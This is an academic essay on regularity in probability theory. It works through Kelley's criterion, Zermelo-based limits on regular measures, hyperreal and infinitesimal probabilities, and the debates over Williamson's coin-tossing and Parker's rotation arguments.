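The condition uses what Kelley calls the intersection number of a class of events. For each finite list of events from the class, with repeats allowed, we find the largest fraction of the list's entries that have an outcome in common. The intersection number is the greatest lower bound of these fractions over all such lists.

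For example, suppose the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, and the class consists of "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "1 or 3". If a list contains each event once, every outcome belongs to two of the three, so the fraction is 2/3. No list gives a lower fraction, because in any list at least one of the three events makes up at most a third of the entries, and the outcome outside that event belongs to all the other entries. The intersection number is therefore 2/3. A list of n different disjoint events gives a fraction of 1/n, so a class with infinitely many disjoint events has intersection number 0.

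In the example, the probabilities of the three events always add up to 2, so 2/3 is also the highest value that all three can reach at once. Kelley proves that this holds in general. If a class has intersection number r, some finitely additive measure gives every event in it a probability of at least r, and r is the highest value for which this is possible. No higher value is possible because if every event in the class has probability at least s, then for any list of n of them, the expected number that happen is at least sn. Some outcome must therefore belong to at least sn of the listed events, which means s can't be greater than r. Proving that some measure reaches r takes a theorem from functional analysis.

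Kelley's criterion is that an algebra carries a regular measure if and only if we can divide its non-empty events into countably many classes, each with a positive intersection number. Given a regular measure, we put the events with probability above 1/2 in one class, those above 1/3 in another, and so on. Conversely, given such classes, we choose for each class a measure whose values on that class all exceed some fixed positive number, and average these measures with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The average is positive for every non-empty event.

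An algebra with only countably many events always passes the test, because each event can have a class to itself. To construct a suitable measure, we can list the non-empty events, pick an outcome from each, and give the outcomes weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. So a person whose language has countably many sentences can give a positive real-valued probability to every possible event she can describe, including a hit on the exact centre of the board. She can also stay close to the uniform measure by giving it a weight of 0.99 and the constructed measure a weight of 0.01.

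This seems to me a better position for a defender of regularity than the literature's emphasis on infinitesimals suggests. Its drawback is that the points she can describe get a positive probability while nearly all the others get probability 0 or no probability at all, although nothing about the board makes the describable points more likely. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues for a real-valued measure that preserves "enough" regularity. He says that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and that such a measure is sufficient for the cases that do.

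Kelley's test implies a simpler one. A class with positive intersection number r contains at most 1/r disjoint events, so countably many such classes together contain only countably many disjoint events. An algebra with an uncountable family of disjoint non-empty events therefore carries no regular real-valued measure.

An algebra of events can have no uncountable family of disjoint events and still have no regular measure, meaning one that gives every non-empty event a positive value. Mathematicians long conjectured that the absence of such a family was enough to guarantee a regular measure, according to *Kelley's Theorem and Some Related Results* (2019). Alfred Tarski also conjectured that an algebra would have one if its non-empty events could be divided into a sequence of classes, with at most n mutually disjoint events in the nth. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning Measures on Boolean Algebras*,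 constructed an algebra that meets this stronger condition but has no regular measure.

### A part must be less probable than the whole

Both tests concern real-valued measures. The counting argument works because 0 is the only non-negative real number below 1/n for every positive integer n. A number system with infinitesimals also has positive numbers below every 1/n, so we need an argument with fewer assumptions about the values.

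Mancosu and Massas, building on a definition of Pruss's, let probabilities take values in any system with an order, a least element 0 and an addition that behaves as usual. Crucially, if x is less than y, then x + z must be less than y + z. Some values may be incomparable, and the system doesn't need multiplication. Probabilities must still be finitely additive.

In any such system, a measure is regular if and only if every event is more probable than each of its proper parts. Suppose P is regular and A is a proper part of B. The outcomes in B but not in A form a non-empty event C, so P(C) is greater than 0. By additivity,

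P(B) = P(A) + P(C) > P(A) + 0 = P(A).

For the converse, suppose every event is more probable than its proper parts. The empty set has probability 0 and is a proper part of every non-empty event, so every non-empty event has a probability above 0.

In the previous section, the idea that adding a possible point makes an event more likely was about comparisons of confidence. Here we apply it to numerical probabilities, so an event can't have the same value as a proper part of it. The question is then whether there are enough values to meet this requirement.

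### Zermelo's theorem

In 1904 Ernst Zermelo published a proof that any set can be well-ordered, meaning that its members can be arranged in a list that may continue past infinity. Mancosu and Massas use a theorem implicit in that paper, which Akihiro Kanamori made explicit in 1997. By this theorem, for any rule f that assigns a member of a set X to each subset of X, there are subsets A and B such that A is a proper part of B and f(A) = f(B).

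To find them, we first apply f to the empty set and collect the result, which is a member of X. We then apply f to the set of everything collected so far. If the result is new, we collect it too and repeat. After infinitely many steps, we apply f to the set of everything collected up to that point and carry on.

We can't collect a new member at every stage, because X would eventually run out, however large it is. So there is a first stage at which f, applied to the collected set B, yields a member x that is already in B. We collected x at an earlier stage, when f yielded it for the set A collected by then. Therefore f(A) = x = f(B), and A is a proper subset of B because x belongs to B but not to A.

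Suppose X has just two members, a and b, and f maps the empty set to a and {a} to b. It must also map {a, b} to a or b, so {a, b} has the same value as either the empty set or {a}.

Cantor had already proved that every set has more subsets than members, so f must give some two subsets the same value. That alone doesn't rule out regularity, because two unrelated events can have the same probability. Zermelo's argument shows that f gives the same value to two subsets, one of which strictly contains the other, and regularity forbids this for probabilities.

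### Too many outcomes for the values

Let P be a probability measure on all subsets of a sample space, and suppose the space has at least as many outcomes as P has possible values. Then we can label each value with a different outcome. For each event E, let f(E) be the outcome that labels P(E). By Zermelo's theorem, there are events A and B such that A is a proper part of B and f(A) = f(B). A and B therefore have the same probability, so the outcomes in B but not in A form a possible event with probability zero, and P is not regular.

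Mancosu and Massas's main result is that no regular measure is defined on all subsets of the sample space if there are at least as many outcomes as available values. *A note on ded κ and the part-whole principle* (Li 2026) gives the short derivation used here. Mancosu and Massas also show that if an infinite sample space is the same size as the set of values, there are as many outcomes with probability 0 as there are outcomes in total.

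For real-valued measures, the counting argument is still stronger, because it covers any uncountable sample space and requires only that each single outcome be an event. But the new theorem also applies to measures that take infinitesimal values.

Pruss proved an earlier version in *Cardinality and Bayesian Regularity* (2012, published in 2013), which requires strictly more outcomes than values. The proof puts the outcomes in some order and defines S(x), for each outcome x, as the event containing everything before x. If x comes before y, then S(x) is a proper part of S(y), so a regular measure must give S(y) a higher value. Each outcome therefore has an event with a different value, so a regular measure needs at least as many values as there are outcomes.

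The difference between the theorems matters for a dart board. The simplest hyperreal numbers are built from infinite sequences of real numbers, so there are only as many of them as there are real numbers, and the board has that many points too. Pruss's theorem leaves this case open because the points don't outnumber the values, but the theorem of Mancosu and Massas excludes it. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg constructed a regular hyperreal-valued measure on all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, which agrees with length up to an infinitesimal wherever length is defined. Their number system must therefore have more members than there are real numbers.

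An advantage of Pruss's proof is that it needs probabilities only for single outcomes and the events S(x), not for every subset. With the usual order on the interval from 0 to 1, S(x) is the event that X is less than x. So even someone who wants hyperreal probabilities only for points and intervals needs at least as many values as there are points.

### How many values are enough?

Hofweber, however, shows in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* that for any algebra of events on any sample space, there is a regular measure with values in some hyperreal field. If the sample space is infinite, the field need have no more elements than the space has subsets. For any real-valued probability measure on those events, there is also a regular measure that differs from it by at most an infinitesimal.

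A proof by Hofweber and Ralf Schindler uses the compactness theorem of logic. The idea is that any finite number of events divide the sample space into finitely many non-empty pieces. We can give each piece a positive real probability, with a total of 1, so additivity and regularity cause no conflict among those events. By the compactness theorem, if we can satisfy every finite selection from a set of such requirements, we can satisfy all of them at once in some number system with the same first-order properties as the real numbers. (These are the properties that we can state by talking about numbers but not about sets of numbers.)

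So a total regular measure is impossible if there are no more values than outcomes, and we can always find one with as many values as there are subsets. The generalized continuum hypothesis states that no size lies strictly between the size of an infinite set and the size of the collection of its subsets. Assuming this hypothesis, Mancosu and Massas show that, for any infinite sample space, some hyperreal field of a given size can carry a total regular measure exactly when that size is greater than the number of outcomes.

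The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, but Li shows that the countable case doesn't require it. Let the outcomes be the fractions, and for each real number r, let A(r) be the set of fractions below r. If r is less than s, there is a fraction between them, so A(r) is a proper part of A(s) and a regular measure must give it a lower value. A regular measure therefore has at least as many values as there are real numbers. The measure with weights 1/2, 1/4 and so on has no more values than that.

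Li's general method is to look for the longest chains of subsets, in which each subset is a proper part of the next. In some models of set theory without the generalized continuum hypothesis, even the longest chains for certain uncountable sample spaces have fewer members than the space has subsets. It is still an open question whether a total regular measure could then take fewer values than there are subsets.

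### Fewer events, fewer values

All of this changes if we don't need to measure every subset. Let the sample space be any infinite set, and let the events be its finite subsets and their complements, called cofinite sets. For a positive infinitesimal ε, Mancosu and Massas give each finite set with n members the probability nε, and its complement 1 − nε.

To check additivity, suppose A leaves out k outcomes and B consists of n of those. Their union leaves out k − n outcomes, and

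(1 − kε) + nε = 1 − (k − n)ε,

as it should. Two finite disjoint sets cause no difficulty, and two cofinite sets always overlap. Every non-empty event has a positive value, so the measure is regular.

This works for any number of outcomes, even in a number system with only countably many members. For an uncountable sample space, a regular measure on these events can take its values in a number field if and only if the field contains infinitesimals. So the simplest hyperreal numbers are enough here, although they are not enough for a dart board when every set of points is an event. But this measure leaves the probability of "the dart hits the left half" undefined, because that event is neither finite nor cofinite.

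Removing events doesn't always help. Suppose we pair off the outcomes of an infinite sample space and count a set as an event only if it contains both members or neither member of each pair. No single outcome is then an event, and we have removed as many subsets as we started with. But the pairs now behave like single outcomes, and there are as many pairs as there were outcomes, so Zermelo's theorem applies again.

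In other cases, removing events solves the problem. Mancosu and Massas consider the sets of counting numbers whose membership a computer program can decide. There are countably many such sets because there are countably many programs. If the counting numbers have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the probability of each set is a number that a program can calculate to any precision. Countably many values are enough for these events, although they are not enough for all subsets of the counting numbers. Whether the problem arises depends on how the events contain one another, which neither the number of outcomes nor the number of events determines.

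### The arms race

Lewis thought that infinitesimals would preserve regularity, and cited Bernstein and Wattenberg. Hájek replies that they had dealt with one dart thrown at one interval, whereas Lewis believed that there are more possible worlds than points on a line. Hájek calls the dispute "a kind of arms race". Critics defeat real-valued regularity with an uncountable sample space, so its defenders add infinitesimals. The critics then choose a larger sample space, the defenders choose a richer number system, and so on.

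A critic could continue by imagining a dart thrown at an interval of hyperreal numbers. Any point on it is surrounded by intervals of width ε, for every positive infinitesimal ε in the system. If the probability of hitting such an interval equals its width, the probability of hitting the point is below every positive value in the system, so it is 0. This repeats the argument about strips around the middle line on a smaller scale. It assumes that probability matches width, but Pruss's theorem doesn't need that assumption.

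The critic can use Zermelo's theorem to make an even simpler argument. Whatever number system the defender proposes, let the outcomes be the members of that system. No regular measure with values in that system is defined on every set of these outcomes.

Hájek concludes that the critic can always win, because every number system fails for some sample space. But by Hofweber's theorem, some number system works for any sample space the critic chooses, so the defender can always reply. The two results are compatible because whoever chooses last wins. The dispute is therefore really about whether a theory of probability must fix its number system before the sample space is chosen.

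Hofweber thinks that numbers are tools for representing differences in probability, and that no single system of numbers has to work in every case. He compares them with the numbers we use for the sizes of collections. The counting numbers can measure finite collections, but we need infinite cardinal numbers to measure the collection of all counting numbers. No cardinal number measures the collection of all cardinals, but we still accept cardinals as the right measure of the sets they do fit.

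Hájek objects that this kind of tailoring departs from Kolmogorov, whose axioms specify the range of values at the outset. He asks what the additivity axiom will look like if we don't know what the values are. Hofweber answers that we can replace "a function into the real numbers" with "a function into a suitable hyperreal field" and leave the other axioms alone. This works for finite additivity. Countable additivity is harder, because the usual definition of an infinite sum depends on a property of the real numbers that hyperreal fields lack.

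I think Hofweber is right that we should choose the sample space first and then the values. We already choose a sample space to suit the problem, and it is no stranger to choose the values to suit the sample space. A person can still compare her credences about different problems. For example, to compare a dart throw with an endless series of coin tosses, she can form one sample space for both and choose a field of values for it.

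His theorem guarantees only that some field of the right size works, though he says that any field larger than the collection of events is enough. The comparison with cardinal numbers is also imperfect, because set theorists have a standard way to extend the counting numbers to the infinite cardinals, while there are many different hyperreal fields, even of the same size, and the theorem doesn't determine which field to use or which measure on it.

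The theorems show that no single number system can give every non-empty subset of every sample space a positive probability. They don't show that anyone has to give a possible event probability 0 in a particular problem, unless she insists on real numbers or another system too small for that problem.

The possibilities a person can't rule out may also be too numerous to form a set. Pruss suggests propositions of the form "there are exactly n island universes", where n can be infinite and island universes are disconnected from each other in space and time. If she can't rule out any cardinal number n, she has as many possibilities as there are cardinals, and the cardinals don't form a set. Hájek mentions that doxastic possibilities might be too numerous in this way. Neither Hofweber's theorem nor Kolmogorov's axioms would then cover all of them at once, because both start with a set of outcomes.

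## Would infinitesimal probabilities solve the problem?

Hofweber's theorem guarantees defenders of regularity enough infinitesimals to give every point of a dart board a positive probability. Abraham Robinson showed in 1961 how to add infinitesimals to the real numbers without contradiction, and Bernstein and Wattenberg applied them to the dart in 1969. Philosophers who recommend infinitesimal probabilities mostly follow two works from 1980, Brian Skyrms's *Causal Necessity* and David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. Lewis, who wrote elsewhere that "zero chance is no chance", wanted infinitesimals for chances as well as credences.

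Infinitesimal chances would help us compare theories about the laws of nature, for instance. Suppose the whole history of a world is an endless series of coin tosses, and the long-run share of heads is 1/10. On one theory the share is exactly 1/10, and on a vaguer one it is between 1/20 and 1/2. The precise theory surely fits this world better, but on the ordinary measure the actual series has chance 0 on either theory. If every series has a positive chance, the actual one is more probable on the precise theory, because that theory divides the probability among fewer series. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, count this among the benefits of infinitesimals.

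Skyrms already saw that regularity conflicts with other principles we might want, including that shifting an event in space or time shouldn't change its probability. Most of the later dispute is about this conflict.

### From finite ratios to infinitesimals

A defender also needs a way to calculate the probability of an infinite event from its outcomes, since ordinary infinite sums don't work with infinitesimals. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011) provide one in *Non-Archimedean Probability* (a non-Archimedean number system is one that contains infinitesimals). Wenmackers later used the same theory to define remote possibility.

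We start by giving each outcome a positive real weight, which fixes how probable the outcomes are relative to one another. In a fair lottery, every ticket has weight 1. For any finite set of outcomes, we calculate what share of its total weight belongs to an event A. This share is the probability of A given that the outcome is in the finite set, and it is an ordinary real number. Finally, we let the finite sets grow to take in every outcome, and take a limit that doesn't round infinitesimals down to 0.

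Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each counting number, and let the finite sets be the first ticket, the first two tickets, the first three, and so on. Ticket 7 has a share of 0 in the first six sets, then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and so on. The ordinary limit of this sequence is 0, but the generalized limit treats the whole sequence as a number.

We use a free ultrafilter, as in Vovk's reading of Kolmogorov's remark, to decide when two sequences represent the same number. The ultrafilter sorts sets of positions into "big" and "small", with finite sets always small. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a big set of positions, and one number is less than another if its sequence is lower on a big set of positions. We add and multiply sequences position by position. The numbers constructed this way are called hyperreal numbers.

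The sequence for ticket 7 is positive at all but six positions, so it represents a positive number. But for any whole number m, the sequence is below 1/m from some position on. Ticket 7 therefore has a positive infinitesimal probability. Let α be the infinite number represented by 1, 2, 3, …. The sequence for ticket 7 agrees with 1, 1/2, 1/3, … from the seventh position on, so the ticket's probability is 1/α. The same reasoning gives every other ticket probability 1/α.

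### Which values are fixed?

Any million tickets have a probability of 1,000,000/α, and "any ticket except 7" has a probability of 1 − 1/α. The probability of an even-numbered ticket depends on the ultrafilter. Among the first n tickets, the share of even ones is exactly 1/2 if n is even, and 1/2 − 1/(2n) if n is odd. The set of even positions and the set of odd positions can't both be big, and nothing about the lottery determines which one is.

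Wenmackers and Horsten at first replied that the choice of ultrafilter makes only infinitesimal differences. Benci and colleagues accept Kremer's result, in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* (2014), that the differences can be much larger. For example, let S contain ticket 2, tickets 7 to 24, tickets 121 to 720, and so on, where each block starts just after one factorial and ends at the next. S contains 19/24, or 79%, of the first 24 tickets, about 16% of the first 120, 86% of the first 720 and 12% of the first 5,040. As the blocks get longer, the highs approach 100% and the lows approach 0%.

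Each new ticket changes the share of S only slightly, so on every swing the share passes close to all the values in between. For example, it approaches 30% along some infinite set of positions. Under some ultrafilter, that set is big, and S then has a probability infinitesimally close to 0.3.

| Event | Probability | Effect of the ultrafilter |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 7 | 1/α | None |
| One of the first million tickets | 1,000,000/α | None |
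| Any ticket except 7 | 1 − 1/α | None |
| An even ticket | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) | An infinitesimal difference |
| A ticket in S | Anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1 | Almost the whole range |

Even this table assumes that the finite sets add tickets in numerical order, but the general theory allows any finite sets. We can enlarge any finite set of tickets into one with twice as many odd tickets as even ones, and an ultrafilter can count such sets as big. The odd tickets then have a probability of about 2/3, although every ticket still has the same probability. Fairness between single tickets fixes the probabilities of finite sets, and of sets that leave out finitely many tickets, only in terms of one ticket's probability, and it fixes very little about most other sets.

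We could avoid the ambiguity about even tickets by counting only the first 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, … tickets. The winning ticket then has a probability of exactly 1/2 of being even, and exactly 1/m of being a multiple of any number m. But this is a further choice that the description "a fair lottery on the counting numbers" doesn't require.

### The axioms, and a new kind of sum

Benci and colleagues give five axioms, which amount to the following:

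1. Every subset of the sample space is an event, and probabilities belong to an ordered field that contains the real numbers.
2. The empty set has probability 0, and every other event has a positive probability.
3. The whole sample space has probability 1.
4. The probabilities of two disjoint events add up.
5. The probability of A given any non-empty finite set is a real number, and the probability of A is the generalized limit of these numbers as the finite sets grow.

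The first axiom doesn't specify the field from which probabilities take their values. We build the field from the sample space, so the theorems about sample spaces with too many outcomes for the available values don't apply.

The fifth axiom replaces countable additivity, which fails for the lottery. If we add the tickets' probabilities one at a time, the running totals are 1/α, 2/α, 3/α and so on. An ordinary infinite sum would be the smallest number at least as large as every total. But if u is at least that large, so is u − 1/α, so there is no smallest such number.

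To add infinitely many weights in the new theory, we add them over each finite set and then take the generalized limit. The weights of all the tickets add up to α. The probability of any event is the sum of its weights divided by the sum of all the weights, just as with a die. Benci and colleagues call this "perfect additivity" because it works for uncountable events too. For example, the probabilities of the points on a dart board add up to 1.

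Some familiar sums change. For example, the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1 − 1/2^α instead of 1, because the sum of the first n terms is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If ticket n in a lottery has probability 1/2ⁿ, the probabilities then add up to infinitesimally less than 1, and we have to increase each one slightly to make up the difference.

The fifth axiom also rules out some reasonable probability assignments. The machine described earlier prints 0 half the time and otherwise prints a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If 0 has a probability of about 1/2 and 0.3 has an infinitesimal probability, then the probability of 0.3, given that the machine prints either 0 or 0.3, is a positive infinitesimal, but the axiom requires it to be a real number. If we keep the same sample space, this machine is a counterexample to Benci and colleagues' claim that every ordinary probability function has one of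 theirs within an infinitesimal of it on every event.

We can avoid the problem by splitting up the outcome 0. Suppose that on every run the machine tosses a hidden coin and draws a hidden number, then prints 0 if the coin lands heads and the hidden number otherwise. "Prints 0" now covers as many outcomes as all the other results together, and all the outcomes can have the same weight. The outcomes of tossing a coin that might land on its edge need to be split up too, because with only heads, tails and edge as outcomes, the theory gives "edge" a positive real probability and can't make it infinitesimal.

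### Heads forever, from the second toss

In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that heads on every toss must have probability 0 even if we allow infinitesimals. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let A be heads on every toss, and let B be heads on every toss from the second onwards. A happens if the first toss lands heads and B happens too. The tosses are independent, so

P(A) = 1/2 × P(B).

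But B is a series of tosses exactly like A, except that it starts a second later. If the delay makes no difference, A and B have the same probability x, so x = x/2. The only solution is x = 0, in the hyperreals as well as the reals.

Nobody in the debate denies the first equation. A defender of regularity has to say that B is twice as probable as A, and so must explain why it is wrong to treat them as alike.

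Parker (2019) reports in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* that Colin Howson objected that the two events have different structures. If each outcome is an endless sequence of results, A contains only one sequence, heads forever. B contains both that sequence and tails followed by heads forever, so the members of A and B can't be paired one to one. Howson (2019) maintains in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* that this refutes Williamson's argument.

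Parker answers that Williamson was comparing physical processes, in which each toss of A corresponds to the next toss of B, one second later. We can describe B as a choice between two sequences, but only by bringing in an unrelated first toss. In the same way, winning the lottery today is equivalent to winning it and either having tuna for lunch or not, but lunch isn't part of winning the lottery.

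Benci and colleagues object instead that Williamson has mixed up two models. Their example is an urn that contains one ticket for each counting number. If we remove ticket 1 and condition on the rest, each remaining ticket has probability 1/(α − 1). If we renumber the remaining tickets 1, 2, 3 and so on, each has probability 1/α. The two answers don't contradict each other, because they belong to different ways of matching tickets with numbers. Similarly, we can start our record of the coin with the first toss or with the second. "Heads forever" has the same probability x in both records, but it stands for A in one and for B in the other. In a single record that covers both events, B has probability 2x.

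This shows that a regular model of the coin is consistent, which Williamson didn't dispute. Parker replies that the argument concerns accuracy. If A and B have the same chance, then any single model that gives them different probabilities is wrong about the coin, even if it is consistent. He supports the premise with two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and the local circumstances. Together they imply that two events that differ only in when they happen have the same chance. Hofweber rejects the second assumption, at least for infinite series of tosses.

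Ruth Weintraub tried to find a physical difference between A and B, a response Parker returned to in *Weintraub's Response to Williamson's Coin Flip Argument* (2021). The times of B's tosses are a proper part of the times of A's, and she suggested in correspondence with Parker that this is like heating one rod for longer than another. But heating a rod for longer gives it more energy, and nothing comparable happens to the coin. A second coin started at the same time as B goes through the same process as the first coin did, and there seems to be no reason for its chance of landing heads forever to differ.

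We could also try to derive P(A) = P(B) from the mathematics of coin tossing. On the ordinary measure, an event has the same probability as the corresponding event one toss later. *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument* (2019) recasts the argument in these terms and concludes that it still fails. A defender of regularity can accept this principle for events that involve finitely many tosses, where it holds exactly, but reject it for A. Parker agrees that fairness and independence alone don't yield P(A) = P(B). The derivation also requires countable additivity or something like it, which his opponents have already given up.

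The argument is therefore strongest for chance. It is weaker for credence, because it is equally natural to think that anyone offered the same prize on A or on B should take B. B happens whenever A does, and also when the first toss lands tails and all the others land heads. On Easwaran's view, a person can choose B while giving both events probability 0, because B weakly dominates A as a bet, so she doesn't need to claim that starting a second later doubles the probability of getting all heads.

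### Turning the circle by one radian

A spinner raises the same difficulty without an endless series of events. Let C be the set of points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on radians round a circle. These points are all distinct, because if the points for two different whole numbers m and n coincided, the difference between m and n would be a whole multiple of 2π, and π would be rational.

Now rotate C by 1 radian. The point at 0 moves to 1, the point at 1 moves to 2, and so on. The rotated set contains every point of C except the one at 0, and no others. By finite additivity,

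P(C) = P(rotated C) + P(the point at 0).

If rotation makes no difference to probability, the original and rotated sets are equally probable, so the point at 0 has probability 0. If the measure is regular, that point has a positive probability, so the rotated set is less probable than the original, even if the difference is only infinitesimal.

Parker uses only one model, though Benci and colleagues treat his argument as a repeat of Williamson's mistake. He assumes a single probability function on the circle and asks whether it can give a set and its rotated copy the same probability. He needs only the premise that a perfectly symmetric spinner is possible, though he admits that no standard principle of physics guarantees this.

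A defender of regularity might find the result unsurprising, since a part should be less probable than the whole. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* (Parker 2012) therefore constructs cases in which the two sets share no members. One such case comes from dividing the circle into seven equal arcs, which also divides C into seven pieces. Each arc is about 0.9 radians long, so a rotation of 1 radian moves it clear of its old position, and the piece of C in that arc doesn't overlap its rotated copy. If every piece had the same probability as its copy, C would have the same probability as the rotated C, which it doesn't. So at least one piece differs in probability from its copy, although the two have the same shape and don't overlap.

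Reflections have the same problem. Any rotation is the result of two reflections, so at least one of them must change the probability of some set.

Parker's physical example uses a needle that turns at constant speed while pairs of particles appear at random in a vacuum nearby. If chances are regular, the chance that a pair appears while the needle is at one of the angles in a given set must sometimes change when we rotate the set, even if the old and new sets don't overlap. Parker concludes that the laws of physics vary with place or time, or that they don't determine these chances, or that there are no such chances. Similarly, a person with regular credences can't always give a set of angles on a spinner the same credence as its rotated copies, however little she knows about the spinner and however symmetric her information.

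The last of Parker's options deserves more attention than he gives it. DiBella's ordering of intervals and points suggests a way to combine symmetry with regularity for simpler events. The probability of an event made up of finitely many arcs and points can be its share of the circumference plus ε times DiBella's score, where the whole circle scores 0. These probabilities are additive, positive for every non-empty event, and unchanged by rotation. Problems arise only with infinite sets of scattered points like C, and someone could refuse to give those a probability.

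No instrument with finite precision could determine whether a spinner had stopped in C, because every arc, however short, contains both points in C and points outside it. C is therefore dense, although Parker describes such sets as nowhere dense.

But if C is left out, Hájek would count the gap as a failure of regularity. Benci and colleagues couldn't accept the gap because they want every set of outcomes to be an event. Parker adds that defenders of regularity turned to infinitesimals because of exact dart throws and endless tosses, so they can hardly dismiss his examples as unrealistic.

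### Distinctions that nobody draws

Easwaran's main complaint is that hyperreal probabilities contain too much information. A person can already tell the middle line of a dart board from the empty set because the line contains possible outcomes. Hyperreal probabilities add many other distinctions that don't correspond to anything in her beliefs.

In the lottery on the counting numbers, for example, a hyperreal measure has to specify whether an odd ticket is exactly as likely as an even one. If tickets are added to the finite sets in order, either the two probabilities are equal or the odd one is greater by the infinitesimal 1/α. Someone who thinks the lottery is fair may have no view about which is true, and nothing in her evidence would help her form one.

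Easwaran also argues that no physical being can have hyperreal credences, because a person's credences depend on her physical state and real numbers are enough to describe any physical quantity. According to Benci and colleagues, he concedes that both premises might be controversial. They point out that some physical models use hyperreals, and add that a theory of probability should cover thought experiments regardless of what physicists conclude. The first reply is weak, because using hyperreals in a model doesn't show that anything in the world has a hyperreal value. The second is better, but accepting it means giving up the claim that hyperreals describe what actual people believe.

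Benci and colleagues suggest a more promising reply, which is to consider every measure that fits a description such as "a fair lottery" and accept only what is true on all of them. Statisticians already use families of ordinary measures this way when evidence doesn't determine exact probabilities. Ticket 7 has a positive infinitesimal probability on every such measure, so we can accept that it has one. But it is indeterminate whether an odd ticket is more likely than an even one, because this is true on some of the measures and false on others.

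They think the family can even guide choices. Odd tickets are at least as probable as even ones on every measure in their example, and more probable on some, so you might reasonably bet on odd. But this advantage comes from counting the tickets in order. If we count in pairs with the even ticket first (2, 1, 4, 3 and so on), the even tickets have the advantage instead, although neither the tickets nor the draw has changed. If we allow both orders, neither bet has the advantage. The more of these arbitrary choices we remove, the closer we come to the real-valued probabilities and sets of outcomes that Easwaran recommended.

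### Which infinitesimal?

A related objection is that nobody can specify which infinitesimal they mean, since the axiom of choice doesn't single out one free ultrafilter. Hájek raised this worry tentatively in 2003, and Easwaran pressed it in 2014.

Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, separates two versions of the objection. The first, that no one can define a particular system of hyperreal numbers, is mistaken, because mathematicians can define one even though the axiom of choice is involved. He thinks the second, central version still holds, because for any regular measure with infinitesimal values, there is another with the same intuitive features and different infinitesimals.

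We can split each probability into the nearest real number and an infinitesimal remainder, then double every remainder to get a new measure. The probabilities of disjoint events still add, the whole sample space still has probability 1, and every possible event still has a probability above 0. The new measure also ranks events in the same order, but a point on the dart board that had probability ε now has 2ε. So if a person's confidence shows only in how she ranks events, it can't determine which of the two measures is hers.

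We need a further rule to exclude the doubled measure. For the lottery, perfect additivity would exclude it, since α tickets with a probability of 2/α each would add up to 2. For the coin, we could require that heads on all the odd-numbered tosses be exactly independent of heads on all the even-numbered ones. Doubling violates this, because the product of the two probabilities becomes four times as large while the probability of both together only doubles. But perfect additivity depends on generalized limits, which depend on an ultrafilter, so we would still have to choose an ultrafilter.

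Benci and colleagues observe that ordinary probabilities can be arbitrary too, not just infinitesimal ones. The ordinary measure on a dart board leaves some sets of points without a probability, and there may be no physical reason to treat those sets differently. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks ordinary probabilities capture every physical fact about chance. It is less troubling for a person who has no opinion about those sets, since leaving them without a probability describes her beliefs more accurately than choosing a number would.

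### Doubling the probability by waiting

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) sketches a theory on which Williamson's events have different probabilities, a result he welcomes. He starts from the chance that something hasn't happened by a given time. If a fair coin is tossed at times 1, 2, 3, …, the chance that no toss has landed tails by time t is 1/2^t for any whole number t. Ord proposes replacing t with ω, his name for the infinite number represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, which gives heads forever a probability of 1/2^ω.

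If the tossing starts one toss later, there is one fewer toss before ω, so the probability of heads forever doubles to 1/2^(ω−1). Ord lists this doubling among the theory's attractive properties. Williamson's equation x = x/2 does not arise, because the second event has probability 2x.

The same rule gives neat answers to other questions. Getting either heads forever or tails forever is twice as probable as getting heads forever. Ord says that tossing the coin twice as often squares the probability. If the first toss is at time 1, this is off by a factor of 2, because there are 2ω − 1 tosses by time ω rather than 2ω. The probability that a radioactive atom never decays is also a positive infinitesimal, and it is smaller when the decay rate is higher.

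The rule also applies to separate coins. If one coin starts a second after another, it has twice the chance of landing heads forever, although the two coins and the people tossing them are exactly alike. Chance then depends on the date, as Parker said a regular theory would require. To make the theory definite, Ord needs a zero point and a unit for measuring time, and suggests the Big Bang and the Planck time, an extremely short interval used in physics. These choices make no difference to many comparisons. For example, a coin that starts one toss later has twice the chance wherever we put the zero.

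Stopping at ω is harder to justify. One difficulty, which Ord calls "spillover", is that ω comes after every finite time, but so does ω/2, and there is no first infinite time. Stopping at ω/2 would make the probability of heads forever 1/2^(ω/2), which is infinitely larger than 1/2^ω. Ord does not yet have a principled reason for choosing ω, and suggests that we might adopt it as a unit, as people once adopted a platinum rod as the metre.

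An argument by Easwaran makes this problem look worse. Suppose the probability of heads forever is some infinitesimal ε. We can always find an infinite hyperreal number of tosses N for which 1/2^N is larger than ε. A run of N heads includes heads on every ordinary toss, so heads forever should be at least as probable as the run. Heads forever would then be more probable than ε, whichever infinitesimal we chose. Pruss gives a similar argument about lotteries. Easwaran concludes that we shouldn't compare probabilities for ordinary series with those for series of hyperreal length.

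Benci and colleagues think the comparison is legitimate but deny that the longer run has probability 1/2^N. Their construction requires a larger field of numbers for a series of N tosses, and it gives the longer run a smaller probability than heads forever. This removes the contradiction, but Ord can't give the same answer without changing his theory, because he gets his value by counting tosses up to an infinite number.

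In Williamson's example, heads on every toss from the second onwards is exactly twice as probable as heads on every toss from the first, whether we stop at ω or ω/2 and whichever ultrafilter we use. Williamson and Parker find it incredible that the chances of a coin would differ by this factor of 2. A defender of regularity can attribute the size of the infinitesimal to an arbitrary choice, but the doubling follows from regularity, fairness and independence alone.
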